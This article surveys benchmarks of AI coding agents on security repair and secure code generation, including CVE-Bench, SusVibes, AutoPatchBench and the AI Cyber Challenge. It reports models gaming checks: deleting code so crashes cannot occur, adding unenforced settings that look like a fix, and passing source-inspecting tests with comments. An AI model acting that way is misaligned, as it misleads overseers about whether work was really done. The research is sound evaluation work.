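### Patches that pass every test the agent can see

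An agent that can run a project's tests has a natural stopping point when they all pass. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, independent researcher Gatti Pinheiro (2026) examined what happens when those tests don't include the security tests. He built CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects.

At least two other benchmarks are named CVE-Bench. Steel's *CVE-Bench* leaderboard covers one from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, in which agents exploit vulnerabilities in web applications instead of repairing them. Another, with 509 CVEs, concerns repair and appears in Wei and colleagues' list of earlier benchmarks.

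In Gatti Pinheiro's experiment, agents worked from the full security advisory, a description of the attack with no location, or a location with only a hint of the problem. Each agent could search and edit the code and run the existing tests for up to 20 turns. He gave them no general command line, to keep them from looking up the official fix, and this restriction may have held some models back. He then added a hidden file of security tests and ran it with the project's regression tests.

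| Model | Full advisory (of 20) | Attack described (of 20) | Location given (of 20) | Total (of 60) | Runs that broke existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 6 |

The models succeeded in 124 of the 300 runs. The OpenAI models did better than Poolside's two Laguna models, but the differences within each family were not statistically significant. Many of the failures were easy to see, since GPT-5.5 and Laguna M.1 each ended 16 to 20 of their 60 runs without editing anything.

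Other failures were much harder to spot. One involved JupyterHub, which gives groups of people access to computing notebooks on a shared server. CVE-2026-40864 let an attacker bypass JupyterHub's protection against cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a malicious website visited by a logged-in JupyterHub user makes their browser send JupyterHub a request, which it treats as the user's own. The usual defence is to require a secret token that other websites don't have.

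JupyterHub waived this requirement for some requests, depending on a label that the browser attaches. The label `navigate` means the browser is opening a page, and `no-cors` covers certain simple requests that one website can send to another without being able to read the reply. The attack used the `no-cors` exemption.

GPT-5.4 mini received a description of the attack but no file name. It found the right file and correctly identified the exemptions as too broad. It removed the exemption for `navigate` and unlabelled requests but left the one for `no-cors`. Every regression test passed because none covered this difference, but the attack still worked. A reviewer would have seen a stricter rule in the right file, a plausible explanation and passing tests.

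In another run, GPT-5.5 worked out that the library python-multipart needed limits on the number and size of the headers it accepts. On its last turn, it added three settings for these limits but no code to enforce them. Someone reading a list of changes could easily mistake the new settings for a fix.

Gatti Pinheiro describes patches that pass every visible test but leave the flaw in place as a recurring pattern, and considers them the most dangerous kind of failure. He does not count them, so his benchmark gives no false discovery rate to compare with the Java figure. The benchmark does show that the problem persisted in newer models that could run tests and revise their work. Because the tests already passed, running them did not prompt further revision.

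### Security tests that rejected valid repairs

Some of the hidden tests were also faulty. Many of the official fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet write the missing ones from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix. He confirmed that each test file failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one, but on 28 May 2026 he reported that five of the security tests had rejected valid repairs that differed from the official fix.

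Correcting the tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four runs out of 60. The ranking stayed the same, but the OpenAI models' advantage over the Laguna models became statistically significant in every comparison. The original check could not have revealed the fault because it confirmed only that the tests accepted one correct repair, not that they accepted others.

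An exploit test can overstate the number of insecure patches as well as miss some. The test for VUL4J-10 passes only if the program throws a Java `IOException` when given a path containing a null character. A patch that rejected the path with a different error would fix the vulnerability but still count as insecure. Al-Maamari confirmed that all 64 official fixes passed their tests, but this does not show whether a different secure fix would also pass, so a few of the 33 patches that appeared exploitable may be secure.

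## New code that works and can be attacked

A repair starts with a flaw someone has already found, but when a model writes a new feature, nobody has looked for flaws yet and the request usually doesn't mention security. A user who asks for a tool that unpacks archives will check that ordinary archives unpack. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that a tool can pass this check and still let a specially made archive write files outside the folder it is unpacked into. Several benchmarks now give models such requests, run functional tests on the resulting code and then attack it.

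### Why the two checks need a joint score

These benchmarks report a joint score, the share of all attempts that pass the functional tests and also resist the attack. Suppose three models each write 100 programs, and no attack works on a program that is broken:

| Model | Programs that work | Programs that resist the attack | Programs that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 20 |
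| C (writes empty programs) | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Models A and B each produce 20 programs that work and are safe to use. B's security score is 30 points higher only because 30 more of its programs don't work. Model C has a perfect security score, but none of its programs work. Averaging the functional and security scores doesn't help much, since C would still get 50, compared with 60 for A and B.

Separate pass rates for function and security don't show how many programs pass both checks. If half of a model's programs work and half resist the attack, the share that do both could be anything from 0% to 50%. To find that share, researchers have to run both checks on each program and record the two results together. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) write the combined result as E = F × S, where F (function) and S (security) are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

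Two other measures describe the programs that work but are insecure. The gap is the share of working programs minus the joint score, which is 60 points for A and 30 for B. The insecure share is the proportion of working programs on which the attack succeeds, 75% for A and 60% for B. This is the false discovery rate from the Java experiment, applied to new code. The insecure share matters most to someone whose program has just passed its tests, but it can make a weak model look better than it is if the model completes only a few easy tasks.

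### Complete web backends

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used a joint score in *BaxBench*, where a model writes the complete backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The benchmark has 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The model receives a description of the application and a specification of the requests that the server must accept. The testers run the finished program in an isolated container and send it ordinary requests, then attacks. Because they interact with the program only from outside, they can try the same exploit whether the program is in Python or Go.

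In one scenario, a calculator server receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. The shortest solution passes the text to the programming language's built-in evaluator, which calculates every result correctly but also runs program code. The exploit sends code instead of an expression and checks whether the server ran it. A secure calculator would parse the text itself and accept only numbers and arithmetic operators.

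For other attacks, the testers look for evidence on the server. They can check whether a request exposed a planted file, changed the database or used up the machine's memory.

The best model in the original experiment, OpenAI's o1, produced working backends for 62% of the tasks. On average, Vero and colleagues successfully attacked around half of the working programs from each model.

Results from October 2026 are better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of the 28 scenarios in Python, one with direct calls to a model and two with a coding agent. When the prompt didn't mention security, 73 of the 84 backends worked and 51 of those also resisted the exploits, so 30% of the working backends were insecure. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of frameworks, since these runs used two popular ones and the original average covers all 14.

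All these figures probably overstate security, because a backend counts as secure if the prepared exploits fail. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new exploits for the original scenarios. The new exploits matched or outperformed the experts', which lowered the estimate of how many backends were secure.

Their method also guards against exploits that don't work. The model runs each exploit against a sample backend, then makes a second version by adding or removing the vulnerability, working from a description of the flaw without seeing the exploit's code. The method keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the other one. Von Arx and colleagues used it to build 40 new scenarios for less than $4 each, plus about 15 minutes of human checking. Writing one by hand had taken about three hours.

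### Single functions

The same gap appears in much smaller programs. CWEval, by Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), has 119 tasks in five programming languages. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a comment describing what the function should do, and writes the rest. According to De Moura and colleagues, who used CWEval for their comparison of successive models, each task has a functional test and a security test that runs the function on an input made to trigger one particular weakness. Each task also comes with two sample solutions, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both tests.

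A typical task is to write code that adds a message to a log with the time in front of it. Almost every model that de Moura and colleagues tested inserted the message without removing line breaks. An attacker can then send a message that contains a line break followed by a false entry, which looks genuine to anyone who reads the log.

The results also depend on the libraries a model uses. In tasks where a program must verify a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The insecure programs checked the signature but accepted more signing algorithms than they should have. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it can read a token, so nearly all the models named one. A higher score in one language may therefore reflect a safer library rather than a better understanding of the attack.

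### Features added to existing projects

Agents that work on existing software have more context, and they can run the project's tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies vibe coding, which means telling an agent what a program should do and accepting its code with little review. Its benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from open-source Python projects. Human developers originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that they later fixed.

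For each security fix, the researchers took the version of the project before the fix and had an agent delete the feature. Another agent wrote a request for the feature that described its behaviour but didn't mention the security problem. The functional tests came from the old version of the project, and the security tests came from the developers' later fix. The original human code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed code had to pass both. The researchers also read every security test and rewrote those that only the developers' own solution could pass. Tests with this flaw caused CVE-Bench to reject valid fixes.

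The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions averaged 175 lines. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks. The table shows the results for SWE-agent.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
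| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

Claude produced by far the most working solutions, but Gemini 3 Pro produced slightly more that both worked and were secure. Zhao and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro the most secure model because it did best on the tasks that all four models could complete. That comparison involves few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 24 to 37 in each framework.

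One of Claude's insecure solutions was for Django, a widely used web framework. The task was to write the function that compares a password with the stored one. Claude's function immediately rejected accounts with no usable password. Django's own code does extra work before rejecting them, so the response takes about as long as for any other login. Without that delay, an attacker can time the responses to learn which usernames exist. The function still returns the right result, so it would pass an ordinary test. The flaw is much less serious than one that lets a stranger run code on the server, but both count equally in the score.

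SusVibes can't show that agents write less secure code than people do. It includes only tasks where the original human solution was vulnerable, so the human developers' first attempts would have a joint score of zero. This selection also means the percentages apply to features that are easy to get wrong, not to new code in general.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee compared the security of patches by models and human developers in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025). They used SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, along with the changes developers made in response. Meta's model Llama 3.3 wrote patches for more than 20,000 of these issues without an agent framework. Scans of the patches showed that the model introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the human developers. The researchers also found many vulnerabilities in patches written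 by three agent frameworks for a smaller set of issues.

These findings come from a static-analysis scanner, which can raise false alarms and miss flaws. Such errors could explain a ninefold difference only if they affected the model's patches very differently from the human ones, so Llama's patches were probably less secure. But Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and couldn't explore the projects or run anything, so the ratio may be quite different for current agents.

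### Whether newer models narrow the gap

To find out whether newer models write safer code, de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models from seven companies on CWEval. Google and OpenAI keep their models closed, while the other five companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, let anyone download theirs. The study compared three successive releases from each company and, where possible, smaller versions of the same models. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800. None of the prompts asked for secure code.

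The joint score of every company's main model rose between the first and last release, but no model closed the gap. Among the newest main models, the gap ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap had been 30 points with GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came with GPT-5, whose gap was about 10 points, slightly smaller than its successor's.

A working program from Gemini 3.1 Pro is less likely to be vulnerable than one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though the gap between the functional and joint scores barely changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working programs 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time. The joint score, which counts only programs that are both working and secure, rose from roughly 38% to 66%. The share of working programs that were insecure therefore fell from about 45% to 30%.

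An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Meta's open Llama models. De Moura and colleagues found that it narrowed for all five open model families they tested, at least when they counted either one attempt or the best of 50. Llama therefore seems to have been unrepresentative of open models as a whole.

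Newer models were not safer in every respect. In tasks that involved searching a text, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the user's exact words. The newest ones wrote code that treated the user's words as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This made the program more flexible, but some patterns take an enormous amount of time to match, so an attacker who chooses both the pattern and the text can tie up the server.

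CWEval is also older than most of these models, so they may have seen its tasks during training. De Moura and colleagues note that this could exaggerate the improvement, though it can't explain weaknesses that persisted or came back.

#### Results for newer agents

Memorised solutions are a larger problem for SusVibes, because its tasks come from public projects whose fixes are also public. The security company Endor Labs keeps a leaderboard based on the benchmark. Its testers examine suspicious solutions and disqualify those that an agent appears to have remembered or looked up. They also leave out some tasks whose security tests are too strict. These are the results for successive models from Anthropic in its own agent framework, Claude Code:

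| Model | Working | Working and secure | Gap, in points | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 68 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 50 | 57% |

Fable 5.1's joint score is about six times Sonnet 4's. But the gap between the functional and joint scores is 11 points wider for Fable 5.1, because the functional score rose by more points than the joint score. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure.

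The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), which also reports that Opus 5 had the higher joint score, 46.4% against 41.3%, when the disqualified memorised solutions were counted. Another language model makes the final decision on whether to disqualify each suspicious solution, so the ranking depends partly on that model's judgment.

Some of the successes clearly involved more than recall. One task involved html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The original version cleaned the text first, then converted unusual characters to their ordinary forms. An attacker could write a script tag in wide characters, which passed through the cleaning as harmless text and became a real tag during the conversion. Fable 5.1 rewrote the roughly 300-line cleaning function and put the conversion first. Its code looked very different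 from the developers' fix, and Compagna found no sign that it had consulted that fix.

Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and larger programming tasks, and found lower joint scores. They built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities, favouring those with long fixes in large projects. Six recent agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but their joint scores ranged from 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 achieving the highest joint score.

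Each vulnerability appeared in three versions of the task: filling in missing functions, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Even the best model produced working, secure code in all three versions for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. An agent that avoids a flaw once may therefore introduce it when the request takes a different form. Larger tasks led to fewer working programs but did not make the code less secure.

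Wu and colleagues had to replace many of the security tests in their original data because some only inspected the source code. An agent could pass a few of these by adding the right comments. To check the new tests, the researchers pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable program as comments and confirmed that the program still failed them.

In a test published in July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks from SusVibes and Meta's CyberSecEval to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers were both working and secure.

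Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding software vulnerabilities, funded the test and said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. It has a commercial interest in the result, but the figures are close to those of Wu and colleagues, who used different tasks. The CyberSecEval and SusVibes benchmarks also differ in strictness, since CyberSecEval normally relies on a static detector and SusVibes runs security tests.

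### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy, asking for secure code, helps only a little. In Kabanov's test, an instruction to follow security best practice raised results on repository tasks by 1 to 8 percentage points. The SusVibes prompts in the original experiment already contained a general reminder of this kind, so Claude 4 Sonnet scored 11.8% with the reminder.

Zhao and colleagues then tried giving Claude more specific help. In one version, they told it which type of weakness each task was likely to lead to. The joint score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share of working solutions fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.4%. In another version, Claude first chose the relevant weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code. This raised the joint score to 14.5% but reduced the share of working solutions to 50.0%. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been both working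 and secure stopped working.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a more detailed reminder, written to match the exploits, raised the number of backends that were both working and secure from 51 to 58 out of 84, but the number that worked fell from 73 to 67. The number that were both working and secure rose in two of the three runs and fell in the third, from 18 to 15. Scoring security separately from functionality would have made the reminder look better than it was. Such a reminder is also unrealistic, because a user who doesn't know which attack to expect can't warn the model about it.

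Kabanov got better results by adding separate steps. When the models first had to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the program and how, 43% to 49% of the answers both worked and were secure. Adding a security review after the code was written raised this to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Simply telling the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

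Kabanov concluded that the models can mostly identify the right defence but fail to implement it. In several cases, a model described the defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. The SusVibes results suggest that gaps in knowledge also contribute. Claude selected about seven weaknesses per task from the list, yet it missed about a third of the relevant ones even for the solutions that turned out secure, and 44% for the working but insecure solutions. A reviewer who checks the code only for the weaknesses Claude selected would miss the same ones.

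## Fuzzing and behaviour comparison in AutoPatchBench and the AI Cyber Challenge

Fuzzing doesn't depend on a list of weaknesses, so it can catch ones that a reviewer working from such a list would miss. Two efforts from 2025 used fuzzing, alongside other checks, to test patches that had already stopped an exploit. In April, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 crashes in C and C++ programs. In August, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which autonomous systems found and repaired vulnerabilities in open-source software.

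### Four checks in AutoPatchBench

The crashes in AutoPatchBench come from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found by fuzzing open-source projects. Meta kept a crash only if it happened reliably in the vulnerable version and the developers' fix both stopped it and passed further fuzzing. For its own trial, Meta used 113 of the simpler cases, each with its root cause in a single function.

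A basic repair program showed the model the source code of the functions in the stack trace, the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash, along with the trace itself. The model rewrote one of these functions. The repair program then built the patched version and replayed the input that had caused the crash. If either step failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

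Patches that passed went through two more checks, and the model received no feedback from either. Meta fuzzed the patched program for ten minutes with the same setup that had found the original crash. It then compared the program's internal state with that of the version containing the developers' fix.

Meta found that models sometimes cheated by removing or changing code so that the crash could not occur, especially when they retried within the same conversation. Meta describes these patches only in general terms, but an invented example shows how one could pass the build and fuzzing checks. Suppose an image viewer crashes because it copies each image's comment into a block of memory that is too small for long comments. A model adds a line that leaves the function before the copying starts. The program builds, the crashing image opens, and fuzzing cannot trigger the overflow because the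 faulty code never runs. However, the viewer no longer shows comments. The state comparison should catch this, since the comment is missing from the program's memory after the function returns.

All the models stopped the original crash in around 60% of cases, but only 5% to 11% of cases produced a patch that passed all four checks. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. The results for Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick also include a review by security experts, who compared the 44 patches that survived fuzzing with the developers' fixes:

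| Stage | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Crashes in the trial | 113 |
| Patched program builds and the original crash stops | 73 |
| No crash in ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Same internal state as with the reference patch | 12 |
| Correct according to the experts | 5 |

Fuzzing eliminated 29 of the 73 patches (40%). The reference patches had all survived fuzzing, so most of these crashes probably occurred because the model's patch left the vulnerability open or introduced a new fault. But the experts still rejected 39 of the 44 patches that survived.

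AutoPatchBench doesn't run the projects' functional tests, which might have caught some of those 39. The repair program also made the model change a function from the stack trace even when the mistake was elsewhere, which encouraged patches that suppressed the crash. The trial therefore can't show how often a patch that also passes the functional tests is wrong.

### Good patches that a state comparison can reject

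A model and a developer may change different functions, so Meta needs a common place to compare the two patched versions. A script traces the calls that lead to each patched function and finds where the two paths meet. It then uses a debugger to read both versions' arguments, return values and local variables in the function one level above that point. It repeats this for many inputs produced by fuzzing.

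Some differences are harmless, so the script runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs. It also skips any field with "build" or "time" in its name, because build identifiers had caused false alarms.

Even with these exceptions, the comparison can reject a patch that behaves identically to the reference patch, because the two patched programs can differ in internal state. In the image viewer, the reference patch might reject an overlong comment and store nothing, while another patch rejects it and stores an empty string. The user sees no comment in either case, but the comparison finds a difference and rejects the second patch. Fuzzing makes such cases more likely because it produces many malformed inputs, and a program can often respond to these in several reasonable ways.

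In Meta's trial, the experts found no correct patches among the 32 that the comparison rejected. But they found only five correct patches in total, and a check that wrongly rejects a third of correct patches would still accept all five about one time in eight. The experts could also see the developers' fix, which may have made them less willing to accept a different one.

The comparison's known errors were seven patches that it accepted but the experts rejected. Missing data may explain some of these errors. In some cases, the crashing input never reached the debugger's breakpoint in the reference version, so there was no state to compare.

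Comparing final output instead of internal variables would avoid rejecting a patch just because it works differently inside. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares final output on harmless inputs, which a correct patch should handle in the same way as the reference.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

Seven teams reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The main vulnerabilities were 63 synthetic bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Experts drew on past bugs but wrote these by hand so that models could not recall a published fix. These details come from a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The organisers and members of several teams, most of them from the winner, Team Atlanta, helped write the study.

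Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a correct patch earned up to six points and a working exploit up to two. Both values fell by half over the time allowed. A patch had to build and pass the functional tests, which could include new ones written by the organisers. It also had to stop every known exploit for the vulnerability, including the organisers' own and the proof-of-concept variants from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's exploit could fail.

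The rules also prohibited patches that merely hid a flaw. For example, a patch could not stop a double free, an error in which a program releases the same block of memory twice, by removing every call that releases memory. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

Wrong submissions reduced a team's score. The organisers multiplied its points on each challenge by

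1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its points, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%. A patch that left the vulnerability open lowered r, but one that failed a functional test did not, because developers often revise a patch after a failed test. Even this mild penalty affected the ranking. Theori lost about 16 points and finished third instead of second.

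### How the finalists checked their own patches

Every system rebuilt the patched program and replayed at least one exploit, and six of the seven ran the project's tests. The leading teams added different checks before submitting:

| Team, by final rank | Exploits replayed before submission | Further checks | Correct patches, of those counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | All known | A language model judges whether the patch addresses the root cause | 31 of 37 |
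| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | All known | None | 20 of 63 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Up to 5 | Model review and 25 seconds of fuzzing, for patches written without an exploit | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Model review and 5 minutes of fuzzing | 11 of 11 |

Shellphish's record is consistent with fuzzing being useful, but the team had only 11 counted patches, and Zhang and colleagues note that it may have patched easier vulnerabilities. Theori replayed every exploit it knew and still had two-thirds of its patches rejected. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's rejected patches to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, so the table can't show how much each check helped.

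Team Atlanta used eight repair agents with different methods. The instructions for one of them, reproduced in the team's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, prohibited editing the tests or removing a feature to get around the problem. The agents used shortcuts to test their patches quickly, so a separate part of the system repeated the checks with the organisers' own scripts before submission.

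The team built another agent after seeing models fix the reported error without fully repairing the flaw. *ATLANTIS* (2025), its report on the system, gives an example from the web server nginx. When a request contained a second `Prefer` header, the server freed the memory that held the first but kept the pointer to it, so a third `Prefer` header made the server free the same memory again. The models typically cleared the pointer, which addressed the error in the sanitizer's report, but didn't make the server reject the malformed request, which a complete repair also required. The new agent first writes rules the program should follow, such as how it responds to invalid headers, and then writes the patch with those rules in its instructions.

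### Patches that passed every automatic check

Shen and colleagues' summary of the competition study says that Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code can pass all automatic checks while 16% to 38% of their patches are still semantically wrong, meaning that they don't correctly repair the flaw or they change the program's intended behaviour. The 16% and 38% figures come from different measurements.

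The 38% figure comes from a laboratory experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working exploit and a sanitizer report for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. The agent had three runs per vulnerability and could write up to three patches per run. The researchers built each patched program, replayed the exploit and ran the functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

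Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 of the vulnerabilities, and the experts judged 20 of these results wrong (37.7%). MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's own agents, did worse in the same experiment, with 26 of 57 wrong (45.6%). The study combined three runs for each vulnerability, so both agents would probably have done worse with a single run.

The 16% comes from the competition, where 6 of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches earned no credit. The organisers didn't publish the reasons. Some of the six may have failed against a rival's exploit, in which case an automatic check did catch them. *ATLANTIS* gives a less favourable count. The system submitted patches that passed the team's own checks for 42 vulnerabilities, but only 31 earned points (26% did not). The two counts would agree if the organisers had treated five of the 42 as duplicates, though neither source confirms this.

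The laboratory figure is the better evidence about functional tests, because every patch in it had passed them and people then examined the code.

### Which wrong patches were still exploitable

Zhang and colleagues sort the laboratory errors into five categories but don't say how many patches fell into each:

- **Wrong root cause.** Some programs could get stuck in an endless loop. Agents often set a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that kept the loop going.
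- **Incomplete fix.** One patch was meant to stop XML files from making a program load outside content, but it omitted a critical security setting.
- **Changed behaviour.** A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, for a tool that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links as absolute ones when it only needed to check where they led.
- **New bugs.** One patch removed a call that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead.
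- **Missing knowledge of the project.** In the network analyser Wireshark, some patches relied on the length that a packet reports for itself, which an attacker can falsify.

A later experiment, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 vulnerabilities, using versions from February 2026. The researchers read all 630 patches, and a second person checked 456 of them. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the vulnerabilities correctly, compared with 33 for the older Claude Code. Even so, about 20% of the best combinations' patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination.

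The reviewers found 145 wrong patches. Some had more than one fault, so the counts below add up to 155. The last column is inferred from the published examples, since the researchers don't report attacking the patches again.

| Fault | Count | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Behaviour-breaking |
| Treats the symptom instead of the root cause | 38 | Depends on whether another input reaches the flaw |
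| Guard is too weak or incomplete | 28 | Often still exploitable |
| Uses an unsuitable function or type | 15 | Often still exploitable |
| Uses the wrong kind of defence | 15 | Often still exploitable |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Unclear |

Broken behaviour was the most common fault, affecting 38% of the wrong patches. In several cases, an agent added a correct check but also made the function return early, skipping work it still needed to do.

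The three faults marked as often still exploitable account for 58 entries, which overlap but cover at least 48 different patches. One patch limited how much memory an input could make the program request, but the limit was so loose that enormous requests still got through. For the logging library Log4j, many agents allowed remote lookups over certain protocols when the correct fix was to disable the lookups altogether.

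The 38 patches that treated a symptom are harder to classify. Some agents reset an invalid pointer where the program crashed but did not change the shared function that should have initialised it. This closed the original route to the flaw, but code that reached it by another route could still fail. Others doubled the size of a block of memory, so the program no longer crashed but silently read meaningless data.

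On a rough reading, at least a third of the wrong patches probably left some form of the vulnerability open, and a similar share broke the program's behaviour. But the 145 patches cover only 34 vulnerabilities, and several agents often made the same mistake on the same vulnerability.

Team Atlanta also tested whether a model could pick out correct patches. It gave GPT-5.3 Codex three to ten patches for the same vulnerability that had all passed the automatic checks, and asked it to choose one. On vulnerabilities where at least one candidate was wrong, the model's choices were correct at least as often as the best single agent's patches, and usually more often. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. The method can't help when every candidate is wrong, and the model can still choose a wrong patch when a correct one is available.

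## Patches checked against the tests maintainers wrote for the real fix

Team Atlanta's researchers had to read 630 patches to find the wrong ones. Maintainers often provide a check that takes less work. When they fix a vulnerability, they tend to add a test to catch later changes that bring the flaw back. This maintainers' fix test usually runs the program on the input that used to trigger the flaw and checks how the program handles it. An exploit test checks only that the attack fails, which for a memory error usually means that the program no longer crashes.

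Yu and colleagues used these tests, which they call PoC+ tests, to re-examine patches that had already passed the usual checks. Their benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source C and C++ projects, including PHP, Vim and CPython. They chose popular GitHub projects and reviewed ten years of vulnerability reports by hand. They kept a vulnerability only if they could reproduce it and the project had a functional test suite and a test for the fix. They also excluded fixes that added a feature, because a patch that only repaired the flaw would fail a test for that feature.

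### Results of the second check

The researchers ran three repair systems: PatchAgent, San2Patch and a version of SWE-agent that handles C and C++. Each system made five attempts at each vulnerability with GPT-4.1 and five with Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of 6,270 attempts across the three systems. In the first stage, a patch had to stop the exploit and pass the existing functional tests. The researchers then ran the fix test on the patches that did both.

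| System and model | Passed the first stage | Also passed the fix test | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 523 | 40% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 465 | 42% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 217 | 50% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 205 | 48% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 205 | 32% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 87 | 42% |
| All | 2,952 | 1,702 | 42% |

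Of the 2,952 patches that passed the first stage, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the fix tests, which lowered the success rate from 47.1% of attempts to 27.1%. PatchAgent did best at both stages, although the fix tests rejected about 40% of its apparent successes. Yu and two other researchers had helped build PatchAgent, so they were reporting a flaw in the evaluation of their own tool.

First-stage results could also mislead someone choosing between systems. San2Patch with GPT-4.1 had 93 more first-stage successes than SWE-agent with Claude, but each produced 205 patches that passed the fix test.

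The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209 (28%), at least one patch passed the first stage but none passed the fix test. Another 65 had only patches that passed both stages, 71 had a mixture, and 14 had no patch that passed the first stage. Generating more patches for the 59 and choosing among them would probably not have helped, since none of the up to 30 attempts at each had passed the fix test.

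### How a one-digit string crashed PHP

In the `range()` bug described earlier, the call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed PHP because of a faulty type check. The function has to work out whether its endpoints are numbers or characters, because `range('A', 'E')` returns letters. To do so, it gives each endpoint a type tag, which is a small whole number. Debian's *array.c*, a copy of the PHP source file that contains the function, shows how it chooses the tag:

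| Endpoint | Examples | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number, or a string of several digits | `9`, `'15'` | 4 (integer) |
| Decimal number, or a string that contains one | `9.9`, `'9.9'` | 5 (floating-point number) |
| String that isn't a number | `'A'` | 6 (string) |
| String of one digit | `'0'` | 7 (array) |

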